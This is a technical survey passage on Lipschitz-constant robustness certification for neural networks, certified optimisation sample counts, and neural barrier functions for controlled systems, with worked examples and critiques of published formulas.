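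Shrinking the ball tightens the bound most. For a network with 5 layers of 128 units, the product is 67, while the local bound is 12.2 on a ball of radius 5, 1.6 at radius 0.2, and 0.235 at radius 0.0016. The last bound is essentially exact, because the gradient at the centre also has norm 0.235 and the smallest valid Lipschitz constant cannot be lower than that.

Such local bounds can supply the separate constants Lⱼ for the Voronoi test. The cell of a sample pⱼ lies inside the ball around pⱼ whose radius is the cell's reach, so a constant for the ball is valid on the cell. Certifying monotonicity would require a local version of the bound for partial derivatives.

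A smaller ball gives a smaller L, but as in CLEVER, the ball's radius also caps the classifier's certified radius. Xu and Sivaranjani try eight radii from 1/256 to 1/2 and keep the best result. For 20 MNIST images, the average certified radius was 0.012, which is 6.14 times the average from the product bound. The true radius is probably much larger for most of the test images, because an attack that could change images by up to 0.5 failed on about 96% of them.

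Two of the slope formulas printed in the paper are wrong. For tanh, the formula for the largest slope fails if the range includes zero. On the range from −1 to 2 it gives 0.42, but tanh has slope 1 at zero. For ELU, an activation that flattens gradually for negative inputs, the formula for the smallest slope gives too high a value. A program that used either formula could return an invalid bound. The MNIST networks use ELU, so their certificates depend on the code using a correct formula instead of the printed one.

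### The case for the cheap bound

The product bound uses only one norm per layer, and searching for a good rescaling can tighten it. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer MNIST network, where 31 seconds of rescaling reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94. ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, so rescaling achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

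A designer can also train a network to make the product tight by including the bound in the training objective. Kuang and colleagues also change the activation to one that returns both the cosine and the sine of each input. The squares of the slopes, −sin x and cos x, add to 1, so the layer preserves the length of any very small change, and no unit can go dead as a ReLU can. In classification with a fixed limit on the product, their networks reached a lower loss than four competing designs at most of the limits they tested.

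The product is also simple to program, which makes the program easier to prove correct. Semidefinite solvers sometimes return a solution that slightly violates the constraints. Xu and Sivaranjani check for this and switch to a simpler formula if the check fails, but a rigorous proof would also have to account for rounding in the check.

### A certifier with verified code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier on the product bound and proved its code correct. It bounds the difference between two class scores directly. Let wᵢ be the row of the last weight matrix that produces the score of class i. For a network with k layers, the difference between the scores of classes j and i has Lipschitz constant at most

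Lᵢⱼ = ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ · ‖Wₖ₋₁‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

If class j has the highest score at an input and sᵢ is the score of class i, the prediction stays the same at every distance below

min over i ≠ j of (sⱼ − sᵢ)/Lᵢⱼ.

This is never worse than using √2 · L for the whole network, as in the first section, and it can be much better. Suppose the last matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the norms of the earlier layers multiply to 2, and the top class leads by 0.5. The rows differ by a vector of length 0.63, so the certified radius is 0.5/(2 × 0.63), or about 0.40, compared with 0.13 using √2 · L.

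Power iteration, the usual way to calculate a matrix's spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. Like the slope estimate, it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too low. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. Each step replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and taking the matching root of the new Frobenius norm gives a tighter upper bound. For example, diag(2, 1) has spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm 2.236. After one step the matrix is diag(4, 1), and the square root of its Frobenius norm is 2.031. After two steps, the fourth root is 2.001.

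The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each procedure must guarantee and a verifier checks the proof. The proof shows that the calculated values of Lᵢⱼ are valid, and that if the program certifies a set of scores at radius ε, no input within ε of the original changes the predicted class. It assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and that the network calculates with exact real numbers. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

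Verification was useful in practice because an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues had serious errors. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector at each step of power iteration, so it underestimated the norms of layers with tiny weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The unverified certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58, but an attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. A second error made the certifier accept any output in which all scores were equal, at any radius.

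The table gives the new certifier's results on 10,000 test images per data set. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the program certifies.

| Data set | Radius | Accuracy | Certified | Verified accuracy | Time to calculate the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 min |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 min |
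| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 h |

The bounds need to be calculated only once per network. Checking each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. A change of size 0.3 is small, equivalent to changing one pixel by 30% of the brightness range.

On MNIST, attacks showed that at most about 97.5% of images could be robust, so the certifier missed fewer than 2% of them. The easily computed bound works this well because training kept it small. On CIFAR-10, training reduced accuracy much more. The best networks trained for this kind of certificate are about 30 percentage points more accurate, but the certifier does not support their architectures.

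### When the computer rounds

Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. Adding one million to 0.27 and then subtracting it gives 0.25, while doing the same to 0.29 gives 0.3125. Two values on either side of a rounding boundary can be extremely close and still end up 0.0625 apart, so the network as executed has no useful Lipschitz constant, whatever its weights.

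In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for cases in which this breaks the verified certifier's guarantee. He found certified inputs with a differently classified neighbour on all three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii in the table, he found no counterexample for any certified test image.

Murray then altered the MNIST network as an attacker might, adding a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. With exact arithmetic the change would have almost no effect. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 images, but he found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The false certificates come from rounding. The 2025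 proof does not cover biases, but the bound still holds with them because they cancel when one output is subtracted from another.

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let m(x) be the exact lead of the top class over another class, and m̂(x) the lead that the computer calculates. Let E₀ bound the difference between them at the original input x, and let E₁ bound it at every input within ε. For any such input x′,

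m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − L · ε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − L · ε − E₁.

The program certifies x if the last expression is positive for every other class. To bound the rounding error, it goes layer by layer, multiplying the bound so far by slightly more than the layer's norm and adding a term for new error proportional to the size of the numbers the layer handles. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

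This method rejected all the certificates for which Murray had found counterexamples. On MNIST it certified 95.50% of images, down from 95.74%, but on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. The CIFAR-10 drop was larger because the images have large norms compared with the radius being certified, which makes the rounding error large compared with L · ε. Network size does not explain it, since a network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.16 points on a handwriting task. Measuring the rounding error by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic, instead of assuming the worst case, raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%.

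Murray also calculates the layer norms in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the rounding error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours in exact arithmetic. He checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is not verified. The 2025 certifier has verified code but, unlike Murray's, ignores rounding in the network.

### Comparison with ERAN

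The table compares verified accuracy in percent. ERAN is a public verifier that uses bound propagation and also accounts for rounding. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, in two versions. The 32-bit column for Murray's method includes the 64-bit measurements.

| Data set | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
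| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

ERAN loses more to rounding because it adds an error term to every product in its analysis, and these terms build up with depth and width. The 32-bit column favours ERAN, because Murray modified ERAN to count only part of the rounding. Without this change, ERAN's 32-bit mode reached 90.46% on MNIST and almost nothing on the other four. Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

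The two tools prove slightly different properties. ERAN limits the change in each pixel, and Murray set that limit so that all the allowed changes also lie within his own radius, which made ERAN's task easier. But all five networks were trained to keep the product of their norms small, which favours Murray's method. Without that training, the product could be too loose a bound to certify anything, and ERAN might do better.

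## How many evaluations a certificate needs: certified optimisation

Once a valid L is known, the remaining work is evaluating the function. On a closed, bounded domain, a continuous function is positive everywhere exactly when its minimum is positive, so proving positivity means proving a positive lower bound on the minimum. Certified optimisation also finds a near-minimum and proves how far it can be from the true minimum. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) gives an example from nuclear engineering, in which a simulation returns a multiplication factor. A higher factor means a greater hazard, so a safety authority may want proof of the worst case. If f is the permitted limit minus the factor, the task is to show that f stays positive.

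Most of this literature looks for maxima. The results below are turned upside down to apply to minima.

### The Piyavskii–Shubert method

Piyavskii and Shubert each published the classic method in 1972. It always evaluates f next at the point where the lower envelope is lowest. In one dimension, let a < b be neighbouring samples. Their two cones meet at

x = (a + b)/2 + (f(a) − f(b))/(2L),

where their height is

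m = (f(a) + f(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

This m is the lowest value that f could take between a and b. If it is positive, the interval needs no more evaluations. Otherwise the method evaluates f at x. If the result is v, the lower bound on both new intervals, [a, x] and [x, b], rises to (m + v)/2, halfway from m to v. For [a, x], this follows from substituting m = f(a) − L(x − a) into the formula for the lowest value.

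Take f(x) = (x − 0.5)² + 0.01 on [0, 1], with L = 1:

| Evaluate at | Value | Lower bound on the new intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.260 | −0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | −0.115 |
| 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.026 | −0.045 |
| 0.305 and 0.695 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| 0.445 and 0.555 | 0.013 | −0.016 |
| 0.416 and 0.584 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 0.474 and 0.526 | 0.011 | −0.003 |
| 0.461 and 0.539 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
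| 0.487 and 0.513 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

After 17 evaluations, every interval has a positive bound. Eleven of the samples lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where f is smallest. The rule that uses a single covering radius would need 50 evenly spaced samples.

If f is positive, the order of the evaluations does not affect their number, because every interval with a bound of zero or less has to be split. The order matters if f is negative somewhere, since splitting the interval with the lowest bound first tends to find the violation early. To find the minimum itself, one continues until the lowest bound is within ε of the lowest value of f found.

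*Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) analyses the method in any number of dimensions, where each step has to find the lowest point of the whole envelope, a problem close to computing a Voronoi diagram. Bachoc and colleagues study a method that needs less computation. It divides the domain into cubes, evaluates f at their centres, and always splits the cube with the lowest bound. The lower bound on a cube is the value at its centre minus L times half its diagonal. Apart from the evaluations, the running time grows only as n · log n. Verifiers use the same idea under the name branch and bound.

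### The worst case

Suppose every evaluation returns the same value c. Every certified ball then has radius c/L, and the samples must have a covering radius below c/L. Choosing them one at a time does not help, because each answer is the same as the last. On a unit cube with d inputs, the volumes of the balls must add up to at least 1, so the number of samples is at least

1/(V_d · (c/L)^d),

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The table gives this minimum for c/L = 0.1, along with the number of samples in a regular grid that does the job.

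| Inputs | Minimum from volume | Regular grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | about 2,000 | 14,641 |
| 10 | about 4 billion | about 1.1 trillion |

With ten inputs, halving c/L multiplies the minimum by 1,024.

No arrangement reaches the minimum, because balls that leave no gaps must overlap. But in high dimensions, a regular grid needs far more samples than the best arrangement. Ignoring the extra samples at the edges of the domain, a grid in ten dimensions needs about 47 times as many samples as the A* lattice, which in the plane is the pattern of equilateral triangles.

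### Sukharev's grid

The best arrangement is simpler if distance means the largest difference in any one input, because the certified balls are then cubes. It divides the domain into equal cubes and puts a sample at the centre of each, as *Making good grids* explains. This arrangement is called the Sukharev grid, after Sukharev (*Optimal strategies of the search for an extremum*, 1971). With m cubes along each side, it uses m^d samples and has a covering radius of 1/(2m).

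A short argument shows that nothing can beat it. The unit cube contains (m + 1)^d points whose coordinates are all multiples of 1/m. These points are at least 1/m apart, so a ball of radius less than 1/(2m) contains at most one of them. Any set of samples with a covering radius below 1/(2m) therefore has at least (m + 1)^d members. In ten dimensions, 1,024 samples achieve a covering radius of 1/4, but any smaller radius requires at least 59,049.

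The number of samples a proof will take is often unknown in advance, so one can use an infinite sequence that covers the domain fairly well at every stage. *Dispersion bounds* (LaValle, 2020) gives the covering radius after k samples as a constant times k^(−1/d). The constant is 3/2 for a Sukharev grid refined in stages, 1/ln 4 (about 0.72) for some non-grid sequences, and 1/2 for a complete Sukharev grid of fixed size.

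Under the largest-difference distance, however, the best constant is between 1 and √d times the Euclidean one. The two are equal if, for example, f depends on only one input. If c/L is still 0.1 with ten inputs, a grid with six samples per side is enough, for a total of about 60 million samples instead of 1.1 trillion.

### The theorem of Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz

Certifying a minimum can be much harder than finding it. If f is constant, the first evaluation finds the minimum, but certifying it to within ε takes on the order of (L/ε)^d evaluations, to rule out a hidden dip. Bachoc and colleagues show how the number depends on f. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the best possible method needs

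L^d · ∫ dx / (f(x) − min f + ε)^d

evaluations, where the integral runs over the domain. Regions where f is well above its minimum contribute little. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu had proved the upper bound in one dimension in 1991, and wrote that the extension to several variables "appears to be difficult".

The theorem assumes exact evaluations and a Lipschitz constant L strictly larger than the function's smallest one. At least a fixed fraction of any small ball centred in the domain must lie inside the domain, which rules out isolated points and sharp cusps. Boxes and other convex polytopes with an interior satisfy this. The certificate must also be valid for every function with Lipschitz constant L that fits the samples.

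The proof of the upper bound divides the domain into layers according to the gap between f(x) and the minimum: up to ε, from ε to 2ε, from 2ε to 4ε, and so on. Where the gap is about g, the method stops splitting cubes once they are roughly g/L across. A layer of volume V therefore contains about V · (L/g)^d samples, and adding these counts over all layers gives the integral.

The lower bound comes from the layer that needs the most samples. If a method uses far fewer, at least two balls in that layer, with radii proportional to g/L, contain no sample. Adding a cone-shaped bump to f on one of these balls, or subtracting it, changes no sampled value. If K is the best constant of f and the bump has slope L − K, the altered functions still have Lipschitz constant L. The method gives the same answer for both, but that answer misses the minimum of at least one of them by more than ε. Even a method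 designed with exact knowledge of f would need as many evaluations, because it has to rule out the altered functions.

The bump requires L > K. When L = K, a certificate in two or more dimensions can need far fewer evaluations. For example, let f(x) = L(1 − ‖x‖) + c on the ball of radius 1, with a small c > 0. One evaluation at the centre returns L + c, and its certified ball covers the whole domain, even though f is close to zero along the boundary. Bachoc and colleagues give a similar example in which two evaluations are enough, while the integral grows as a power of 1/ε. They consider this case unrealistic, since someone who does not know f is unlikely to know its best Lipschitz constant.

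The theorem is better for predicting how the number of evaluations grows than for predicting the number itself, because the published constants in its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than a billion even with two inputs.

### Counting samples for positivity

Certifying the minimum of f to an accuracy slightly finer than min f proves that f is positive. Setting ε = min f turns the integral into ∫ dx/f(x)^d. A direct argument gives the same integral with much closer constants.

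Suppose N certified balls cover the domain. Inside the ball of a sample p, f stays above (1 − K/L) · f(p), so the integral of 1/f^d over that ball is at most V_d/(L − K)^d. Adding up the balls gives

N ≥ (L − K)^d / V_d · ∫ dx/f(x)^d.

In the other direction, consider any method that only evaluates f at points that no ball covers yet, as Piyavskii–Shubert does. Shrink every ball to a third of its radius. If p′ is a later sample than p and D is their distance, then D is at least f(p)/L, and f(p′) ≤ f(p) + L · D ≤ 2L · D. The two shrunken radii therefore add up to at most D, so the balls do not overlap. Since f is at most 4/3 · f(p) inside each one,

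N ≤ (4L)^d / (γ · V_d) · ∫ dx/f(x)^d,

where γ is the fraction of each shrunken ball that is sure to lie in the domain.

The samples are therefore densest where f is near zero, with a density of roughly (L/f(x))^d. In the example with 17 evaluations, the integral is about 27, whereas it would be 100 if f were 0.01 everywhere. The same effect kept LipVor far below its guaranteed limit.

The count grows as the minimum δ of f shrinks, at a rate that depends on the shape of f. If f has a single bowl-shaped minimum, the count grows as (1/δ)^(d/2). If f equals δ along a whole surface and rises steadily on either side, the count grows as (1/δ)^(d−1), and if f equals δ throughout a region, it grows as (1/δ)^d. With four inputs, dividing δ by 10 multiplies the count by about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 respectively.

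Malherbe and Vayatis obtain a similar rate for merely finding the optimum of a bowl-shaped function. Their algorithm, LIPO, draws random points and evaluates f only at those that could improve on the best value so far.

### What a loose L costs

For a given f, both bounds grow as L^d when L is large. Using L = 2 instead of 1 in the one-dimensional example raises the number of evaluations from 17 to 37. With five inputs, a product of layer norms that is ten times larger than a bound from semidefinite programming requires about 100,000 times as many evaluations. Minutes or even hours spent on a better bound can easily save more time than they take.

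Bachoc and colleagues conclude that no choice of samples can avoid this penalty, and they suggest looking for a weaker kind of certificate when only a coarse L is available. They also expect noise to raise the exponent in the integral from d to d + 2, because detecting a difference of ε through noise takes about 1/ε² measurements.

### What smoothness buys

A function whose gradient changes slowly needs fewer samples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare three bounds, given here as lower bounds for every x within r of a sample p:

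f(x) ≥ f(p) − L · r,

f(x) ≥ f(p) − ‖∇f(p)‖ · r − ½H · r²,

f(x) ≥ f(p) − ‖∇f(p)‖ · r − ½λ · r² − ⅙T · r³.

Here ∇f(p) is the gradient at p, and H is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient. The number λ measures how sharply f curves downwards at p and is zero if it does not. T is a Lipschitz constant for the matrix of second derivatives. The second bound replaces the steepest slope anywhere with the slope at p, and the third does the same for curvature. The second is at least as good as the first if r ≤ 2(L − ‖∇f(p)‖)/H, and the third is at least as good as the second if r ≤ 3(H − λ)/T.

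In the worst case described above, the second bound can require far fewer samples. Suppose every sample has the value 0.1 and a gradient of zero, with L = H = 1. The Lipschitz bound certifies a radius of 0.1, while the second bound certifies √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45. With ten inputs, the volume-based minimum falls from 4 billion samples to about 1,200. But if H were above 20, the Lipschitz bound would certify a larger radius. ReLU networks do not benefit from the second bound, because their gradients are discontinuous. For monotonicity, where f is a derivative of the network, H has to bound the network's third derivatives.

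Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove that with the second bound, the worst-case number of boxes branch and bound needs to reach a tolerance δ with d inputs grows as (1/δ)^(d/2) instead of (1/δ)^d. They use such bounds to check Lyapunov functions, which guarantee that a controlled system settles near a target state. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing as the system moves. The table gives their times on a graphics processor when V is a two-layer network. For the last column, they used whichever bound was best for each box.

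| System | Number of states | Condition | Lipschitz bound only | With derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | V is positive | 0.16 s | 0.31 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | V decreases | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | V is positive | over 4 h | 0.35 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | V decreases | over 4 h | 13 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | V is positive | over 12 h | 9 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | V decreases | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

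For the pendulum, the Lipschitz bound alone is faster because there are few boxes and each takes less work. For the larger systems, it never finishes within the time limit. For the robot arm, Wei and colleagues also used derivative bounds specific to each box, which may account for part of the improvement.

Their certificates leave out a small ball around the target, where V approaches zero and the boxes would have to become ever smaller. The program can also report success when its lower bound is negative but within the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A strict proof of positivity would need a bound above zero.

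Entesari and Fazlyab measured how much the third bound improves a method that already uses gradients. They calculated which states a simulated quadrotor with a neural network controller could reach within one second. At a tolerance of 0.01, adding the bound reduced the number of boxes from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At 0.001, it reduced the number of boxes from 1.6 million to 435,000, but each box took about three and a half times as long, so the total time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds, which is within the variation between runs.

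Smoothness lowers the exponent but does not remove the dependence on dimension, and Wei and colleagues describe very high-dimensional systems as an open problem. But the number of inputs can be a misleading measure of difficulty for verifiers that also use a network's weights. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many inputs the margin effectively depends on. The estimate is the square of the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, divided by the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if only one input matters and 100 if a hundred matter equally. In a public set of image problems, seven had values above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers tested could solve each one.

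## Certifying a safe region for a controlled system: a neural barrier function

A controlled system, such as a robot arm with its controller, moves through a sequence of states, each of which determines the next. One way to prove the system is safe is to find a region that it never leaves and that contains every permitted starting state but no unsafe state. A barrier function h describes such a region as the set of states where h(x) ≤ 0, called a sublevel set. Recent work often uses a neural network as h.

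Mulagaleti and Del Prete train h together with a controller. Their condition from the first section, h(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α)h(x), lets a negative h approach zero but never exceed it. For example, if α = 0.2 and h(x) = −1, then h can rise to at most −0.8 in the next state, x⁺. Lyapunov functions also yield safe regions, as Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) explain in their survey, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. If such a function V never increases, the system never leaves the region where V is at most some constant c, so V − c is a barrier function.

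The condition must hold at every state in the region, because the proof applies it at each step and the system may leave the region from a single state where it fails. Failures at a small share of the states can also affect a large share of the trajectories. Suppose the system circles a ring and the condition fails on a strip across it, as wide as one step. Even if the strip covers only a hundredth of the ring, every trajectory lands in it once per lap.

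Training checks only finitely many states, so the trained function is only a candidate barrier function. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between training a candidate and checking it. If their check fails at some state, Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest adding that state to the training data and training again.

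### How far apart the samples can be

At each sample p, the program checks a stricter condition than the one it wants to prove everywhere:

h(p⁺) ≤ (1 − α)h(p) − δ at every sample,

h(x⁺) ≤ (1 − ᾱ)h(x) at every state of the region,

where δ ≥ 0 and ᾱ is between α and 1. Let f(x) = (1 − ᾱ)h(x) − h(x⁺), so that the task is to prove f ≥ 0. Since h(p) is at most zero, the check at the sample gives

f(p) ≥ δ + (ᾱ − α) · |h(p)|.

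Let L_h be a Lipschitz constant of h, and L_F one for the map F that takes x to x⁺. Moving x by a distance ε moves x⁺ by at most L_F · ε, which changes h(x⁺) by at most L_h · L_F · ε. It also changes (1 − ᾱ)h(x) by at most (1 − ᾱ) · L_h · ε. So L = L_h · (L_F + 1 − ᾱ) is a Lipschitz constant of f, and the certified ball of p has a radius f(p)/L of at least

ε = (δ + (ᾱ − α) · |h(p)|) / (L_h · (L_F + 1 − ᾱ)).

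The permitted spacing grows away from the edge of the region because the margin between the limit tested at each sample and the limit the certificate needs also grows. With α = 0.2, ᾱ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, a sample with h(p) = −1 passes only if h is at most −0.81 after one step, but the certificate needs h to be at most −0.6, so the margin is 0.21. At the edge, where h(p) = 0, the two limits are −0.01 and 0, so the margin is 0.01.

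In Mulagaleti and Del Prete's example, L_h = 1.6854 and L_F = 1.4325, so the radius is about 0.003 at the edge and about 0.06 at the deepest state, where h = −1.003. Because there are two state variables, the samples can be more than 400 times sparser at the deepest state than at the edge. If ᾱ = α, the spacing is the same everywhere. Setting ᾱ = 1 permits the widest spacing but proves only that the system stays in the region.

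### The experiment

The test system is a variant of the van der Pol oscillator, with two state variables, time steps of 0.1 seconds and a control input between −2 and 2. States within 0.4 of the origin or more than 2.8 from it are unsafe. The system must avoid these states whenever it starts at a distance between 1.2 and 2 from the origin. The barrier network has two layers of 10 tanh units and was trained on 20,000 sampled states.

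To vary the density, the program divides the region into layers by the value of h. A layer's top level is an upper bound on the value h can reach in one step from its bottom level. Each layer uses the spacing for its top level, where |h| is smallest. For ᾱ = 0.4, the deepest layer runs from −1.003 to about −0.66, so its spacing is about 0.04 rather than 0.06.

| ᾱ | Samples at uniform density | Number of layers | Samples with layers | Time with layers |
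|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

Layers reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 19. Evenly spaced levels also reduce it, but by less. The program could probably use even fewer samples, because it uses only the guaranteed lower bound on f(p), even though it has already calculated h(p⁺), which gives f(p) exactly. Wherever the controller steers firmly inwards, the certified balls are larger than the formula assumes.

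The levels approach a limit slightly below zero (−0.0086 for ᾱ = 0.4). The program checks only the states below this limit, since they form a region that the system never leaves. The permitted starting states must therefore satisfy h(x) ≤ −0.0086, not just h(x) ≤ 0.

### A grid of cubes

A regular grid is a simple way to guarantee the spacing. Its Voronoi cells are cubes, and with n state variables, the corners of a cube of side s are s√n/2 from its centre, so setting s = 2ε/√n makes the grid an ε-net.

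For ᾱ = 0.4 and a uniform density, ε is 0.0034 and s is 0.0048. The states that are not unsafe have a total area of about 24, so about a million squares of side s would cover them. The reported 2.8 million samples suggest that the experiment used a finer grid than the formula requires.

The program fills a box with points and discards those outside the layer. This can leave gaps, because a square can overlap the layer while its centre lies just outside, and the states in the overlap then lose their nearest sample. The problem matters most for thin layers. By the formula for the levels, the last of the 32 layers spans less than a millionth in h, so it is far thinner than a square. Samples in neighbouring layers probably fill most of the gaps, but the proof treats each layer separately. A safe program would keep the centre of every square that touches the region and compare the measured f(p)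 with L · ε.

### The Lipschitz constant of the system

The barrier is a neural network, so a valid L_h can be computed from its weights. For L_F, Mulagaleti and Del Prete sample many pairs of states and take the largest slope between them. They describe the result as a lower bound, but the proof needs an upper bound.

With two state variables and smooth equations, the estimate of L_F may be only slightly too low. The controller is the main risk, because its output is cut off at −2 and 2. Suppose it switches from one limit to the other across a strip 0.1 wide. Over a time step of 0.1 seconds, this changes the next state by about 0.4, so the slope across the strip is about 4. Only two samples close together near the strip would reveal this slope. With L_F = 4, the spacing at the edge would need to be about 0.0013 instead of 0.003, which takes about five times as many samples. The existing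 certificate would be invalid, even if the region were safe.

Here the equations and the controller are both known, so a valid bound is possible. Let L_x and L_u bound how fast the next state changes with the current state and with the input, and let L_c be a Lipschitz constant of the controller. Then L_F = L_x + L_u · L_c is a valid bound. Mulagaleti and Del Prete mention this kind of composition as an alternative, but treat the choice of method as outside their paper's scope.

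### Random samples and the half-disc

They also propose a version that uses random samples. A state counts as bad if it would fail the stricter check, and as good otherwise. A bad state may still satisfy the condition that the certificate needs, and it does if a good state lies within ε of it.

If N random samples from a layer are all good, then with confidence 1 − θ the bad states make up at most a fraction

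κ = 7 · ln(2/θ) / (3(N − 1))

of the layer's volume. A ball that contains only bad states cannot have more volume than this, which limits its radius. Mulagaleti and Del Prete conclude that every bad state has a good state within (almost exactly) the radius of the largest such ball.

This conclusion can fail at the edge of a layer. Suppose the bad states form a half-disc of radius R with its flat side along the edge. The largest disc that fits inside has radius R/2, but the midpoint of the flat side is R from the nearest good state. The published sample count uses the area of the bad set, which makes the error smaller. A full disc with the same area as the half-disc has radius R/√2, so the formula underestimates the distance by a factor of √2. In a thin layer the error has no limit. If the bad states fill a stretch of length l in a layer of thickness t, the largest disc has radius t/2, but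 a bad state can be l/2 from the nearest good state.

A small correction repairs the argument. If the nearest good state is at a distance ρ from x, every state of the layer within ρ of x is bad. If at least a fraction γ of the ball around x lies in the layer, then

γ · V_n · ρⁿ ≤ κ · (volume of the layer),

where V_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Near a smooth edge, γ is about 1/2, so about twice as many samples are enough, provided that the layer is thick compared with ρ.

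A smaller κ, ln(1/θ)/N, is also valid, because the probability that N samples all miss a bad set of fraction κ is at most e^(−κN). For 99% confidence, this κ is 4.6/N, compared with about 12.4/N from the published formula. With both changes and γ = 1/2, random sampling takes about six times as many samples as a grid for two state variables, about the same number for five, and about 1/27 as many for ten. Unlike random sampling, the grid leaves no probability of error if L is valid.

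### Systems without a model

Sampling can also certify a system whose equations are unknown, because each sample can record a state and the state that followed it. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei, 2025) uses such samples to build barriers for large networks. Each barrier B is a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as powers of the state variables. Each condition on the barrier requires some quantity to be at most zero, and an optimiser chooses the weights so that every condition holds at every sample with a margin. By the rule with one covering radius r, the largest sampled value η of that quantity must satisfy η + L · r ≤ 0.

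The barrier B can rise for a while along a trajectory because its condition, B(x⁺) ≤ λB(x) + c with λ between 0 and 1, includes the constant c. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* also notes this effect. If B is at least φ on the unsafe states and c ≤ (1 − λ)φ, B can never go from below φ to φ or above.

One example is a building whose rooms have temperatures between 10 and 13. Each room starts between 10 and 11, and temperatures from 12 upwards are unsafe. From 12,000 samples with a covering radius of 0.0071, the optimiser found

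B(x) = 0.0153x⁴ − 0.7x² − 0.7.

The Lipschitz constant of B needs no estimate because B is a polynomial whose steepest slope on the range is 116.26, at x = 13. The constant for the condition along trajectories depends on the unknown system, so Zaker and colleagues estimate it by extreme-value extrapolation. In a footnote, they assume that the estimates are accurate, so the "correctness guarantee" depends on that accuracy.

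The estimated Lipschitz constant is 55.5, which makes L · r about 0.39, while the sampled values leave a margin of about 21.3. The true constant would therefore have to be more than 54 times the estimate to invalidate the certificate. In a second example, with vehicles and 18,816 samples, the factor is about 59.

The theorem only rules out all rooms being in the unsafe range at the same time. But if the estimated constant is valid, the published numbers also imply that B is at most about 127 after one step from any permitted temperature, so every room is below 11 by then.

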